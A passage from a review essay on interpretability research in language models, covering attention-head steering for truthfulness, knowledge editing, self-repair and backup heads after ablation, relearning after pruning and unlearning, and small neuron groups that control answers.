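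They then steered the model by adding a fixed vector to the output of each chosen head as the model generated text. Each head's vector pointed from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. Another model judged whether the answers were truthful and whether they were informative, since a model can avoid every falsehood by giving uninformative answers. The main measure was the product of the two scores.

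For comparison, Wang and Veitch steered 16 random groups of 16 heads in the same way. Steering the heads chosen by probing worked far better (*p* = 1.6 × 10<sup>−8</sup>), and steering random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. Gao and colleagues' over-compliance experiments lacked such a control.

Yet the comparison was not fair, because the probes and the steering vectors came from the same activations. If a head's outputs barely differ between true and false answers, the difference between its average outputs for the two is mostly noise, so steering along it will do little. Steering the same head in a better direction might still have a strong effect on truthfulness.

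### The best edit at each head

Wang and Veitch then used training to find better directions. They paired each true answer with a false answer to the same question and used an objective that raises the probability of the true one relative to the false one, up to a limit. Training the attention output weights throughout the model this way gave a nearly perfect combined score for truthfulness and informativeness, far better than steering had. They treated this result as the best that any edit could achieve.

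They then restricted the training to chosen heads. Let *o* be the outputs of all 32 heads in a layer, joined into one long list, and let *W*<sub>*h*</sub> be the weights that carry the output of head *h* into the residual stream. The edited stream is

*x*<sub>new</sub> = *x*<sub>old</sub> + (*p* · *o*) × (*W*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + *W*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub> + … + *W*<sub>32</sub>*b*<sub>32</sub>)

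Training finds the vectors *p* and *b*<sub>1</sub> to *b*<sub>32</sub>. Each *b*<sub>*h*</sub> is a direction to add to the output of head *h*, like the steering vector in the earlier method. The product *p* · *o*, a single number that varies from token to token, sets how strongly to add it. Wang and Veitch confined the edit to certain heads by fixing *b*<sub>*h*</sub> at zero for all the others. As in ROME, the edit is a rank-one change to a weight matrix, which means that it adds one direction, scaled by one quantity computed from the layer.

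The trained edit worked about as well at the 16 heads chosen by probing as training without the restriction. It was often just as effective at 16 random heads, the same ones that had seemed to have little to do with truthfulness under simple steering. Without this comparison, the result at the probed heads would have looked like excellent evidence that truthfulness is located there.

Training 16 heads might allow enough freedom to produce any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch also trained 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of them worked as well as training without the restriction, and none of the five had a high probing accuracy. If the 24 are typical, about 200 of the model's heads could each work this well alone, although the sample is small and the number could be anywhere from about 70 to 430.

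The other 19 heads did less well, so the choice of head matters, but probing did not predict which heads would be effective.

Wang and Veitch limited which heads the edit changes but not which heads it reads from, because *p* covers the outputs of every head in the layer. An edit at a random head could in principle pick up a signal about truth from a neighbouring head and use it to set the strength of the change. Restricting *p* to the chosen heads as well would show whether this happens. Even if it does, the original inference would still fail, because the edit would have succeeded at a head that does not itself hold the information.

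Training may also have added something new to the model, as learning does in an animal, rather than adjusted a mechanism that was already there. A single-head edit has more than 4,000 adjustable numbers, which the researchers fitted to thousands of pairs of answers. Adding something new would explain why editing so many different heads works, and this possibility is another reason not to treat a successful edit as a discovery about the original model.

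The one advantage of editing the heads chosen by probing was a slightly better score on multiple-choice questions, which depends on the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers rather than on what it writes. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may have more to do with what the model "knows" than with what it writes, but they do not consider the difference rigorous evidence of localization. Their experiments covered only one model and one behaviour, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit does not by itself show where a behaviour is stored.

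### Overriding a stored fact

Defenders of localization can reasonably reply that an edit may override a stored fact without changing the place where it is stored. If layer 5 adds 3 units of support for "Seattle", and an edit makes layer 15 add 8 units for "Paris", the model will answer "Paris" although layer 5 is unchanged. An edit before layer 5 could also work, by changing the input to that layer. Successful edits in other places therefore do not show that tracing was wrong about layer 5.

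Hase and colleagues proposed this explanation themselves, suggesting that many layers could store a fact and that only some happen to do so. They also saw a problem with it, because later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones, so it should matter where a new fact enters. They cite evidence that rearranging a model's layers does great damage, whereas Meng and colleagues had cited work in which reordering layers did little harm.

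If edits override old facts, the old facts should still be in the model. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, found signs of this. They edited Llama 3 8B to give a new answer, then put text about the old answer before the question: a short encyclopedia entry, a repetition of the answer, or a question such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" Without this text, models edited with ROME or a newer method, AlphaEdit, gave the new answer every time. With the encyclopedia entry, they went back to the old answer in 55% of cases for ROME and 73% for AlphaEdit. Xie and colleagues traced the return of the old answer to particular attention heads in later layers, which the edits had not changed.

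Xie and colleagues built their test from cases in which edited models were already known to relapse, so the percentages do not measure how often edited models relapse in general. The added text also mentioned the old answer, and attention heads may have copied it from there without the model recalling anything. Introducing the question with a third answer, neither the old one nor the new one, would help to distinguish copying from recall. If the model repeated the third answer just as often, copying would be the better explanation.

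Even if the override account is right, and successful edits in other layers don't count against tracing, ROME's success in the middle layers is then no longer evidence that facts are stored there. If an edit in layer 15 can succeed when the fact is in layer 5, an edit in layer 5 can also succeed when the fact is in layer 15. The remaining evidence for the middle layers is the tracing itself, especially the experiment in which Meng and colleagues held the feed-forward layers in their corrupted condition, and that evidence concerns where recall happens during a run.

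An edit that seems to erase a fact can also leave the stored fact intact. A better test would disable the place where the fact is supposedly stored, disable equally large regions elsewhere as a control, and then try to recover the old answer, for example with new wordings, reversed questions or a probe.

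## How language models compensate for removed parts

Unless the rest of the system keeps working as before, ablation doesn't measure how much a behaviour depends on the removed part. In language models, the rest of the system often changes. When researchers remove a component, components in later layers also change their output, often offsetting some of the damage. Researchers call this *self-repair* when it happens within a single run, with the weights unchanged. Training a damaged model further can also restore a behaviour, but by changing the weights. This difference matters when locating a behaviour, because whatever sustains it during self-repair was already in the model, whereas retraining may rebuild it somewhere new.

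### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) came across self-repair while working out how GPT-2 Small, a model with 144 attention heads, predicts who receives something. In one example, Mary and John visit a shop, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*, before turning the scores into probabilities. On average, the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher than the other name's, a gap that makes the correct name about 35 times as probable.

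Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". "Interpretability in the Wild" traced this prediction to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, and others steer attention away from it. Three *name movers* then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two *negative name movers* counteract them by lowering the score of whichever name they attend to.

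Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences that contained three unrelated names. The margin fell by only 5%, even though these heads perform the last step of the circuit. Other heads were now copying the name. The researchers called the eight with the largest direct influence on the answer *backup name movers*.

The backup heads were already active before the ablation. Four behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied them, and two favoured the wrong name. The circuit's 26 heads, which include the backups, do not fully account for the model's behaviour. The researchers searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original margin.

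### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a larger model, a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They compared two measures of each layer's importance as the model completed 1,209 factual prompts. A layer's *direct effect* is what its output adds to the score of the model's answer. Its *total effect* is how far that score falls when the layer is ablated and later layers can change in response. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although they had expected it to be at least as large because ablating a layer also removes input to later layers.

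The later layers compensated for the ablated layer in two ways. In the main example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to add more to the answer's score than usual. The researchers named this after the Hydra, the monster of Greek myth that grows new heads. Feed-forward layers near the end of the model, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less once the layer promoting that answer was gone. For ablations in the middle of the model, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. By layer 23, almost all of the response came from feed-forward layers lowering the score less.

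Wang and colleagues had guessed that backups come from *dropout*, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still repairs itself, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, though it may have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break components and so reward robustness, but they call this conjecture.

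### Rescaling and opposing neurons

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair outside these narrow tasks. They ablated single attention heads in several families of models as the models processed ordinary text, replacing each head's output with its output on other text. They measured self-repair as the drop in the right word's score expected from the head's direct effect, minus the actual drop. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

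Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the later layers overcompensated, so the model did better without the head.

Part of the effect came from the way the model rescales the residual stream, rather than from any other head or neuron. Before a model turns the stream into scores, it divides the stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream contributes more to the scores. Suppose the right word has a score of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5. If the head is removed and every other component's output stays the same, the score would fall to 14.5 with the old divisor. If the smaller divisor raises scores by 2%, the score is 14.79, so the loss is 0.21 instead of 0.5.

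Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but caution that the figure is rough. The rescaling also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head they examined closely, the divisor shrank on about 91% of tokens when they substituted values from other text, and on every token when they substituted zero. So some self-repair is a side effect of the ablation method.

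They traced another part of the compensation to neurons that oppose earlier components, as Chinchilla's late feed-forward layers do. In their example, an early component adds *x* to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7*x*, leaving a net effect of 0.3*x*. Removing the early component also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3*x*. No other part has taken over the early component's job, but an experimenter would conclude that the model had restored 70% of the component's direct effect.

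A few such neurons can account for much of the repair. In a Llama model with 11,008 neurons in each layer, the top repairing neuron in the last layer offset at least a tenth of one head's effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons involved varied with the text. In a smaller model, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens.

Opposing neurons do not explain why other heads start copying names. Rushing and Nanda suggest that a signal in the residual stream marks a task as still to be done, and that the first head that can do the task does it and cancels the signal. If that head is missing, the signal persists and a later head responds. When they gave the backup heads the version of the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying names, which supports this idea. But they note that some heads with basic jobs, such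 as continuing a repeated sequence, don't seem to have backups, so the idea cannot hold for every task. They conclude that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components respond to an earlier component's signal in the same fixed proportion before and after the ablation. On their account, an experimenter who removes the signal mistakes the resulting change for a reaction to the loss.

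The researchers gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters simple statements to judge true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted, such as the name of a city. In each model they identified one or two neurons, which they call the *core*, that strongly supported the right verdict. They then set the core's activation to various values and expressed each value as a *dose*:

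*λ* = 2(*m* − *v*) / *Δ*

Here *v* is the new activation, *m* is the midpoint between the neuron's normal activations on the statement and on its partner, and *Δ* is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the statement. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between its activations on the true and false statements, and a dose of −1 gives it its normal activation on the partner.

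Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to the midpoint, 4, is a dose of 0. Setting it to zero, as many ablations do, is a dose of −2 on the true statement, which is stronger than swapping in the opposite signal. On the false statement, where *Δ* has the opposite sign, it is a dose of +2, which strengthens the neuron's normal signal. Averaging the results over both statements would therefore mix two opposite interventions. Replacing the activation with its average over many statements gives a dose close to 0 on average, but the dose can be large for pairs on which the neuron's two activations hardly differ.

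Ahmad and colleagues next measured how much other units, in later layers, contribute to the verdict at each dose. They gave a later unit the activation it would have on the partner statement, with the core at the corresponding dose there, and recorded how far the margin between the right and wrong verdicts fell. For doses between −1 and 1, the unit's contribution *E* roughly follows a straight line:

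*E*(*λ*) = own + *γλ*

The term "own" is what the unit contributes from information that does not come through the core. The slope *γ* is how strongly the core's signal affects the unit's contribution. A unit is a *relay* if its slope is positive, meaning it passes the core's signal on, and a *counterweight* if its slope is negative, meaning it opposes that signal.

An invented example shows how this can be mistaken for a backup. A counterweight has own = 1 and *γ* = −2. The core itself adds 5 to the margin at its normal dose, in proportion to the dose, and nothing else affects the margin.

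| Dose | Core's activation | Core's contribution | Counterweight's contribution | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 6 | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0 (signal removed) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 (signal reversed) | 2 | −5 | 3 | −2 |

Removing the signal eliminates the core's full 5-point contribution, but the margin falls by only 3 because the counterweight goes from lowering the margin by 1 to raising it by 1. The counterweight follows the same rule throughout, and the intermediate dose shows that its effect changes gradually. The effect of a backup that switched on only when the signal failed would stay flat and then rise. Anyone who compared only the normal and ablated runs would wrongly conclude that such a backup had restored 40% of the loss.

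### How well the dose law holds

Of the 81 later units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. (Most of the units were neurons, and the rest were other directions that the weights define.) The researchers fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it on doses of 0.5 and −0.5. The lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation at the test doses, depending on the model. A curve through the same three points predicted the responses at those doses better, so the response is smooth but not exactly straight. The lines also stop fitting beyond a dose of −1, where many zero ablations fall.

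The weights also provide evidence that the relationship exists before the ablation. Later units tended to have steeper slopes when their reading weights more closely matched the core's writing weights, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The match does not predict whether the slope is positive or negative.

The paper's four example units are less like backups than the invented one. "Own" is negative in all four, so when the core's signal is removed (a dose of 0), they still lower the margin, though by less than before, and do not replace the core. Two begin to support the right verdict once the core's signal is partly reversed, a third does so only at about full reversal, and the fourth still opposes the right verdict at that point.

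The core's own effect looks very concentrated. Giving the one or two core neurons their activations from the opposite statement cut the models' total margin by 53% to 57%. But this is a dose of −1, which replaces the right signal with the wrong one instead of just removing it. If the whole model responds about as linearly as its parts do, removing the signal would cut the margin by roughly half as much.

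Ahmad and colleagues tested the law on a circuit they had not chosen by applying doses to two of the name movers in GPT-2 Small. Seven of the ten later heads they tested followed the law. All seven were counterweights, and five were documented backups. But the backups' slopes were between about −0.02 and −0.13, while one negative name mover had a slope of −0.89. Most of the steady opposition in this circuit therefore comes from a head that researchers already knew opposed the name movers.

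The study covers less than its title suggests. Its main experiments use one kind of question and measure the model's verdict at a single token, and the researchers chose units whose writing weights favour or oppose words for truth and falsehood. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out components that are inactive in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. The dose law is a good explanation for much of what earlier studies called self-repair, but such backup components remain a possible explanation too.

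### Removing the main circuit to find its backups

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) assume that some components matter only after others fail. They prove that a completely silent backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of single components in the intact model. They therefore measure the effect of ablating each head first with the main circuit intact and then with it removed. They rank the heads by how much the effect grows, so a head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero.

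In GPT-2 Small, the ranking separated the eight documented backup heads from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. The score fell to 0.40 when the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did about as much damage as losing the name movers, so the backups are specific to the name movers.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to methods that use only the intact model, because Wang and colleagues had found the eight backups by removing the name movers and seeing which heads then mattered. Any method that does the same has an advantage in finding them again. A measure close to theirs scored even higher, at 0.971.

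More independent evidence comes from blocking the backups' response. In Gong and colleagues' version of the task, removing the name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the name movers again but held the backups at their normal outputs, so that they could not respond, the margin fell by a further 0.57. This shows that the backups' response sustains the behaviour. The experiment resembles Glees and Cole's operation on recovered monkeys, in which removing the neighbouring cortex brought the impairment back.

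This is partial migration by the definition used here, because some of the control passed to heads that have been identified. It is only partial because about two-thirds of the original margin remained even with the name movers removed and the backup heads held fixed. Holding fixed the eight heads that the new method ranked highest reduced the margin by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, so the documented list had probably missed some of the heads involved.

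These results fit the dose law better than the word "backup" suggests. The backups already contributed 0.57 before the researchers removed any name movers, and their contribution grew with each of the three removals. A steady response to the name movers' signal would produce this pattern, but so would several backups that switch on at different points. Applying graded doses to all three name movers while holding the other heads fixed would help distinguish these explanations.

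The evidence from other tasks is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their ranking with a direct measure of how much each head contributes to repair. The two agreed in direction in 11 of 12 tests, but their average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads that the method added to an incomplete circuit restored more than random heads did, but they restored more than the next most suitable heads of the same type in only five of the eight.

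### Relearning after pruning

Further training can restore a behaviour that self-repair cannot. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained three small models to label the names of people, places and organizations in news text. They ranked each model's neurons by how much their responses to place names differed from their responses to other words, then *pruned* the top half by permanently setting their weights to zero. (These "neurons" appear, from their numbering, to be positions in each layer's output, like the units in AlKhamissi and colleagues' language localizer.) Lo and colleagues then retrained the models on the labelling task.

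They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of names it finds. A perfect score is 1. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name half pruned | DistilGPT2, place-name half pruned | DistilGPT2, random half pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
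| After 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability and regained nearly all of it within two epochs. Lo and colleagues take the loss as proof that they had removed the model's most important neurons for the task. The DistilGPT2 results count against that conclusion, because removing random neurons did much more damage than removing those that responded most to place names. Without the same comparison for DistilBERT, its collapse may simply be the effect of losing half its units. DistilGPT2 also ended up better than it began, so the extra epochs partly continued its ordinary training.

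The researchers then checked where the concept had moved. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the neurons most responsive to place names fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. DistilGPT2 showed a similar shift towards slightly earlier layers, and in GPT-2 the concept spread almost evenly across the layers. The neurons that came to represent it had often responded to something related before. One in DistilBERT originally responded most to words such as "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs it responded to "Maltese", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus", and after eight it also responded to "Bronze" again.

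Lo and colleagues describe this as the concept relocating, but their evidence for the new location is correlational. To show that the concept moved, they would also have had to prune the new neurons and compare the loss with the loss from pruning the same number of other neurons.

### Whether the old mechanism comes back

A model can recover a damaged behaviour without moving it to different components. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) damaged the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 Small by training the model on sentences that ended with the wrong name. The attention heads that copy names, called name movers, lost their ability to copy the right one. A few epochs of training on correct sentences restored the original mechanism in the same heads.

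The two studies damaged their models in different ways. Pruning destroys weights, so the model has to rebuild the ability from what remains, while training on wrong answers changes weights in ways that later training can reverse. Chhabra and colleagues also trained an undamaged model on correct sentences. One of its backup heads became a regular name mover, and that head's direct contribution to the answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Training can therefore change which heads produce the answer even in an undamaged model, much as practice changed which visual areas mattered in monkeys and people.

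In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used two-layer networks whose weights they could read, so they could check directly whether erased knowledge returns to its old place. Each network learned to recognize when any of several conditions held, such as four particular inputs all being on. The researchers erased one condition without harming the others, then trained the network further and waited for it to recognize at least 80% of the relevant cases again.

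Two common erasure methods barely changed the weights. One runs training in reverse on the unwanted examples, and the other subtracts the weight changes that would strengthen the unwanted knowledge. After either method, the erased condition returned within about ten epochs of retraining when the data included it. When the data covered only the other conditions, it still returned in 46% of the networks erased by the first method and 83% of those erased by the second. In nearly every comparison, more than 90% of the weight change during retraining lay along the same line as the change made by the erasure, so the network was restoring its old encoding rather than building a new one.

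A third method trained a new network to imitate the original on everything except the unwanted condition. The new network's weights were quite different from the original's, and training it on the other conditions never brought the unwanted one back. Training on all the conditions together didn't bring it back within 60 epochs either. It returned only when the researchers trained the network on that condition alone.

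Larger models show signs of the same shallow erasure. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that language models tend to recover unlearned content after training on separate, harmless data. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's internal states before and after unlearning and found that the first two-thirds of the layers had hardly changed. This suggests that the method blocked the output and left earlier processing mostly unchanged, although similar states do not prove that the knowledge is intact.

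If a model quickly relearns a subject it had unlearned, interpreting that speed requires knowing how long a model takes to learn the subject for the first time. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares the two. A model that had unlearned a subject by a standard method regained it within 50 steps of training, while a model that had never seen the subject needed 350. The unlearned model must have kept something that made relearning easier. A third model, trained in a way that steered the subject into designated weights that were then removed, also needed 350 steps. Removing a location can therefore work as well as never having learned the material, at least when training was designed to put the material there.

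Ordinary unlearning can sometimes last as well. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a method that left a model answering only 3% of the forgotten questions correctly, even after further training on other data. When the model was retrained on two of five forgotten topics, its accuracy on the other three was 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. The effects of the other methods compared did not last through further training, so whether removed knowledge returns depends heavily on the removal method.

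### Fixed weights and living brains

A brain keeps learning after an injury, but a deployed language model usually does not, so an ablated model answers its thousandth question with the same damaged network as its first. Its self-repair happens within a single run and does not improve with practice. In monkeys with a silenced lateral intraparietal area (LIP), by contrast, the resulting bias faded over a few hundred trials. Only retraining a language model resembles the recovery that a brain makes over days.

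A lasting loss is weaker evidence of what the removed part did in a language model than in an animal. If an animal still cannot do something months after a lesion, the temporary disturbance of neighbouring areas has had time to wear off, and the loss is fairly good evidence that the missing tissue did something nothing else could easily do. In a model with frozen weights, a disturbance in later layers never wears off, so a behaviour may stay lost even if the removed part only kept those layers within their normal range.

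By choosing what a model trains on after an ablation, researchers can separate kinds of recovery that are difficult to tell apart in animals. Training on text that contains none of the lost behaviour lets the remaining parts readjust, much as a rat without its motor cortex could press its lever correctly after ten days without practice. If the behaviour returns, the model had probably kept what it needed. Training on the behaviour itself, as Lo and colleagues did, is closer to Lashley's rats relearning a visual habit after losing their visual cortex. The model may then learn the behaviour again in parts that did not support it before.

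## Small groups of neurons that control a behaviour

Models sometimes fail to compensate for changes to a few neurons. In some experiments, changing a dozen neurons, or even one, reliably changes a model's answer, while changing random neurons has no effect. These experiments are the best evidence for locating behaviours in neurons. The conclusions they support depend on how the researchers chose the neurons, what they replaced the activations with, and how they measured the effect. An earlier dispute about networks that classify images was mostly about how to measure the effect.

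### Selective units in image classifiers

Many units in an image classifier respond mainly to one class of picture, such as cats. (In most of these networks a unit is a filter that scans the whole picture.) Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether such units matter more than others. They measured each unit's *class selectivity*:

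selectivity = (*μ*<sub>max</sub> − *μ*<sub>rest</sub>) / (*μ*<sub>max</sub> + *μ*<sub>rest</sub>)

Here *μ*<sub>max</sub> is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and *μ*<sub>rest</sub> is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and a unit that responds only to cats scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's overall error increased. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in error was only 0.095. In a network that classifies small photographs it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to increase the error less. The early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and the later layers showed no relationship. The researchers concluded that selective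 units may even harm a network, and that studying networks through such units may be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, did similar ablations but also measured the effect on each class. One of their networks sorted pictures into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Averaged over all 365 classes, those two losses lower overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

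With so many classes, almost any change to the network will hurt one of them by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions, each spread over many units of the same layer, and these did less damage to the worst-affected class. They then removed the units that mattered most for a given class. Removing five lowered that class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten by more than 40, while removing random units had a negligible effect.

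Zhou and colleagues point out that their results are compatible with the earlier ones. A unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy but a fairly good guide to its largest effect on any one class. A researcher who measured only overall accuracy would have concluded that the bed unit hardly matters.

Removing units one at a time can also miss units that duplicate one another. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study that confirmed the findings of Morcos and colleagues when removing single units, but found selectivity mildly beneficial when removing many together.

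Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether a network needs to develop selective units at all. They added a penalty for selectivity to the training objective rather than ablating units afterwards, because a trained network has already come to rely on the units it has. In one network, lowering average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%, and at a selectivity of only 0.12, accuracy was still as good as without the penalty. In another network, cutting selectivity to about a twentieth of its usual level lowered accuracy by two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity made the networks perform worse.

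The penalty could shift a network's selectivity from single units to directions across several units instead of removing it. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective directions and found that these also became less selective as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they hardly changed. Near the output, the network may therefore have kept its information about classes in directions rather than in single units.

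These experiments show that a network can learn the task without selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. Similarly, Lashley's rats could learn a visual habit without the visual cortex, even though intact rats relied on it for the same habit.

### Choosing neurons by their effect

Many researchers doubt that single neurons are useful units for explaining language models, because of superposition. They often use *sparse autoencoders* instead, which are separate networks trained to express a layer's values as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary neurons can describe a circuit as compactly as these features can.

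Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse, partly because they used the positions in a feed-forward layer's output, where the contributions of all its neurons are added together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead and found circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest the circuits are smaller because the non-linear function acts separately on each neuron, but not on each output position, and so encourages features to align with neurons during training.

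They chose neurons by *gradient attribution*, which scores a neuron by its estimated effect on the answer. For subject–verb agreement, they used pairs of prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measured the margin *m*, the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". A neuron's score is

score = (*a* − *a*′) × ∂*m*/∂*a*

where *a* is its activation on the prompt, *a*′ is its activation on the partner, and ∂*m*/∂*a* is the rate at which the margin changes with the activation. Three invented neurons show how this differs from choosing by correlation:

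| Neuron | Activation on "The parents" | Activation on "The parent" | Change in margin per unit of activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| R | 8 | 8 | 0.5 | 0 |

A probe would rank P highest because it distinguishes the prompts best, but P has no effect on the answer. Attribution selects Q. Neuron R affects the margin but has the same activation on both prompts, so it can't signal whether the subject is plural. If researchers have no partner prompt, they can use zero for *a*′, which gives R the highest score of the three, 4. The choice of comparison therefore matters for attribution as much as the replacement value does for ablation.

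Because this rate can vary with the activation, researchers often average it over several steps, a method called *integrated gradients*. Dai and colleagues used it for knowledge neurons. Arora and colleagues got better results with a faster method, RelP, which treats the model's non-linear parts as fixed multipliers when calculating the scores. They still tested the chosen neurons in the original model.

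Attribution gives each neuron a separate score, so it can miss redundant neurons, such as units A and C in the three-unit system. Researchers therefore have to follow a good score with a test of the whole group.

Arora and colleagues ran two such tests on Llama 3.1 8B. In one, they kept the chosen neurons and replaced all the others with their averages, which should preserve the margin if the group is sufficient. In the other, they replaced only the chosen neurons. If nothing outside the group can substitute for it, this should reduce the margin as much as replacing every neuron does. A group of about 200 neurons, out of roughly 459,000 in the model, passed both tests almost perfectly. (The figure of 200 counts the same neuron at two different tokens as two.) The test sentences were new, and some were harder than the example above. For instance, "The athlete that the managers" should continue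 with "like" rather than "likes".

This is much better evidence of location than researchers have for the hallucination neurons. If other neurons could have taken over, the margin would have remained after the group's values were replaced. But the tests replaced only neuron values, so the attention layers kept working, and the group is not the whole mechanism. The new sentences also followed the same four templates as the sentences used to choose the neurons. Hanna and colleagues found little overlap between the circuits for different grammatical tasks, so these 200 neurons may not matter much for grammar in general.

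### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also examined how a version of the same model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They used attribution to pick out 257 neurons. Using automatically written descriptions of what each neuron responds to, they then selected 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

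They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that matched their labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer, although its neurons' descriptions fitted the question just as well, so the descriptions alone would not have revealed which groups control the answer. The researchers chose a suitable constant for each group, so the test shows what effect each group can have, but not how much it normally contributes.

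One neuron in layer 23, from the "say a capital" group, had a large effect on its own. The researchers scaled its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions of this kind. On most questions, this switched the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

This neuron controls which kind of answer the model gives, but it cannot store the capitals. Its output weights are fixed, so it pushes the model in the same direction for every US state. The information that distinguishes Austin from Sacramento must come from elsewhere.

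### Testing every subset of a group

In October 2026 the AI company Goodfire published a similar demonstration with Qwen3-32B. The model correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but removing 18 neurons made it answer "Simba". The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 with those neurons removed and 0.91 with 18 random neurons from the same layers removed instead. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examined how many neurons in such a group are necessary and whether other neurons could have the same effect. It used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

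In his first experiment, a small Qwen model chose between two cities in ten questions about capitals. Yavuz selected 12 neurons whose removal, by setting them to zero, most reduced the margin between the right and wrong options. He then compared different replacements:

| Neurons changed | Replacement | Margin lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12 selected | Zero | 27% |
| 12 selected | Average over other capital questions | About 0% |
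| 12 selected | Value from another capital question | About 0% |
| 12 random | Zero | About 0% |

The neurons' activations were typically about 2.5 in size and varied by only about 0.12 between questions, like those of neuron R above. Setting the activations to zero removed a nearly constant signal that the model relies on. Replacing them with values from a question about another country changed almost nothing, so Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carry information about a particular capital.

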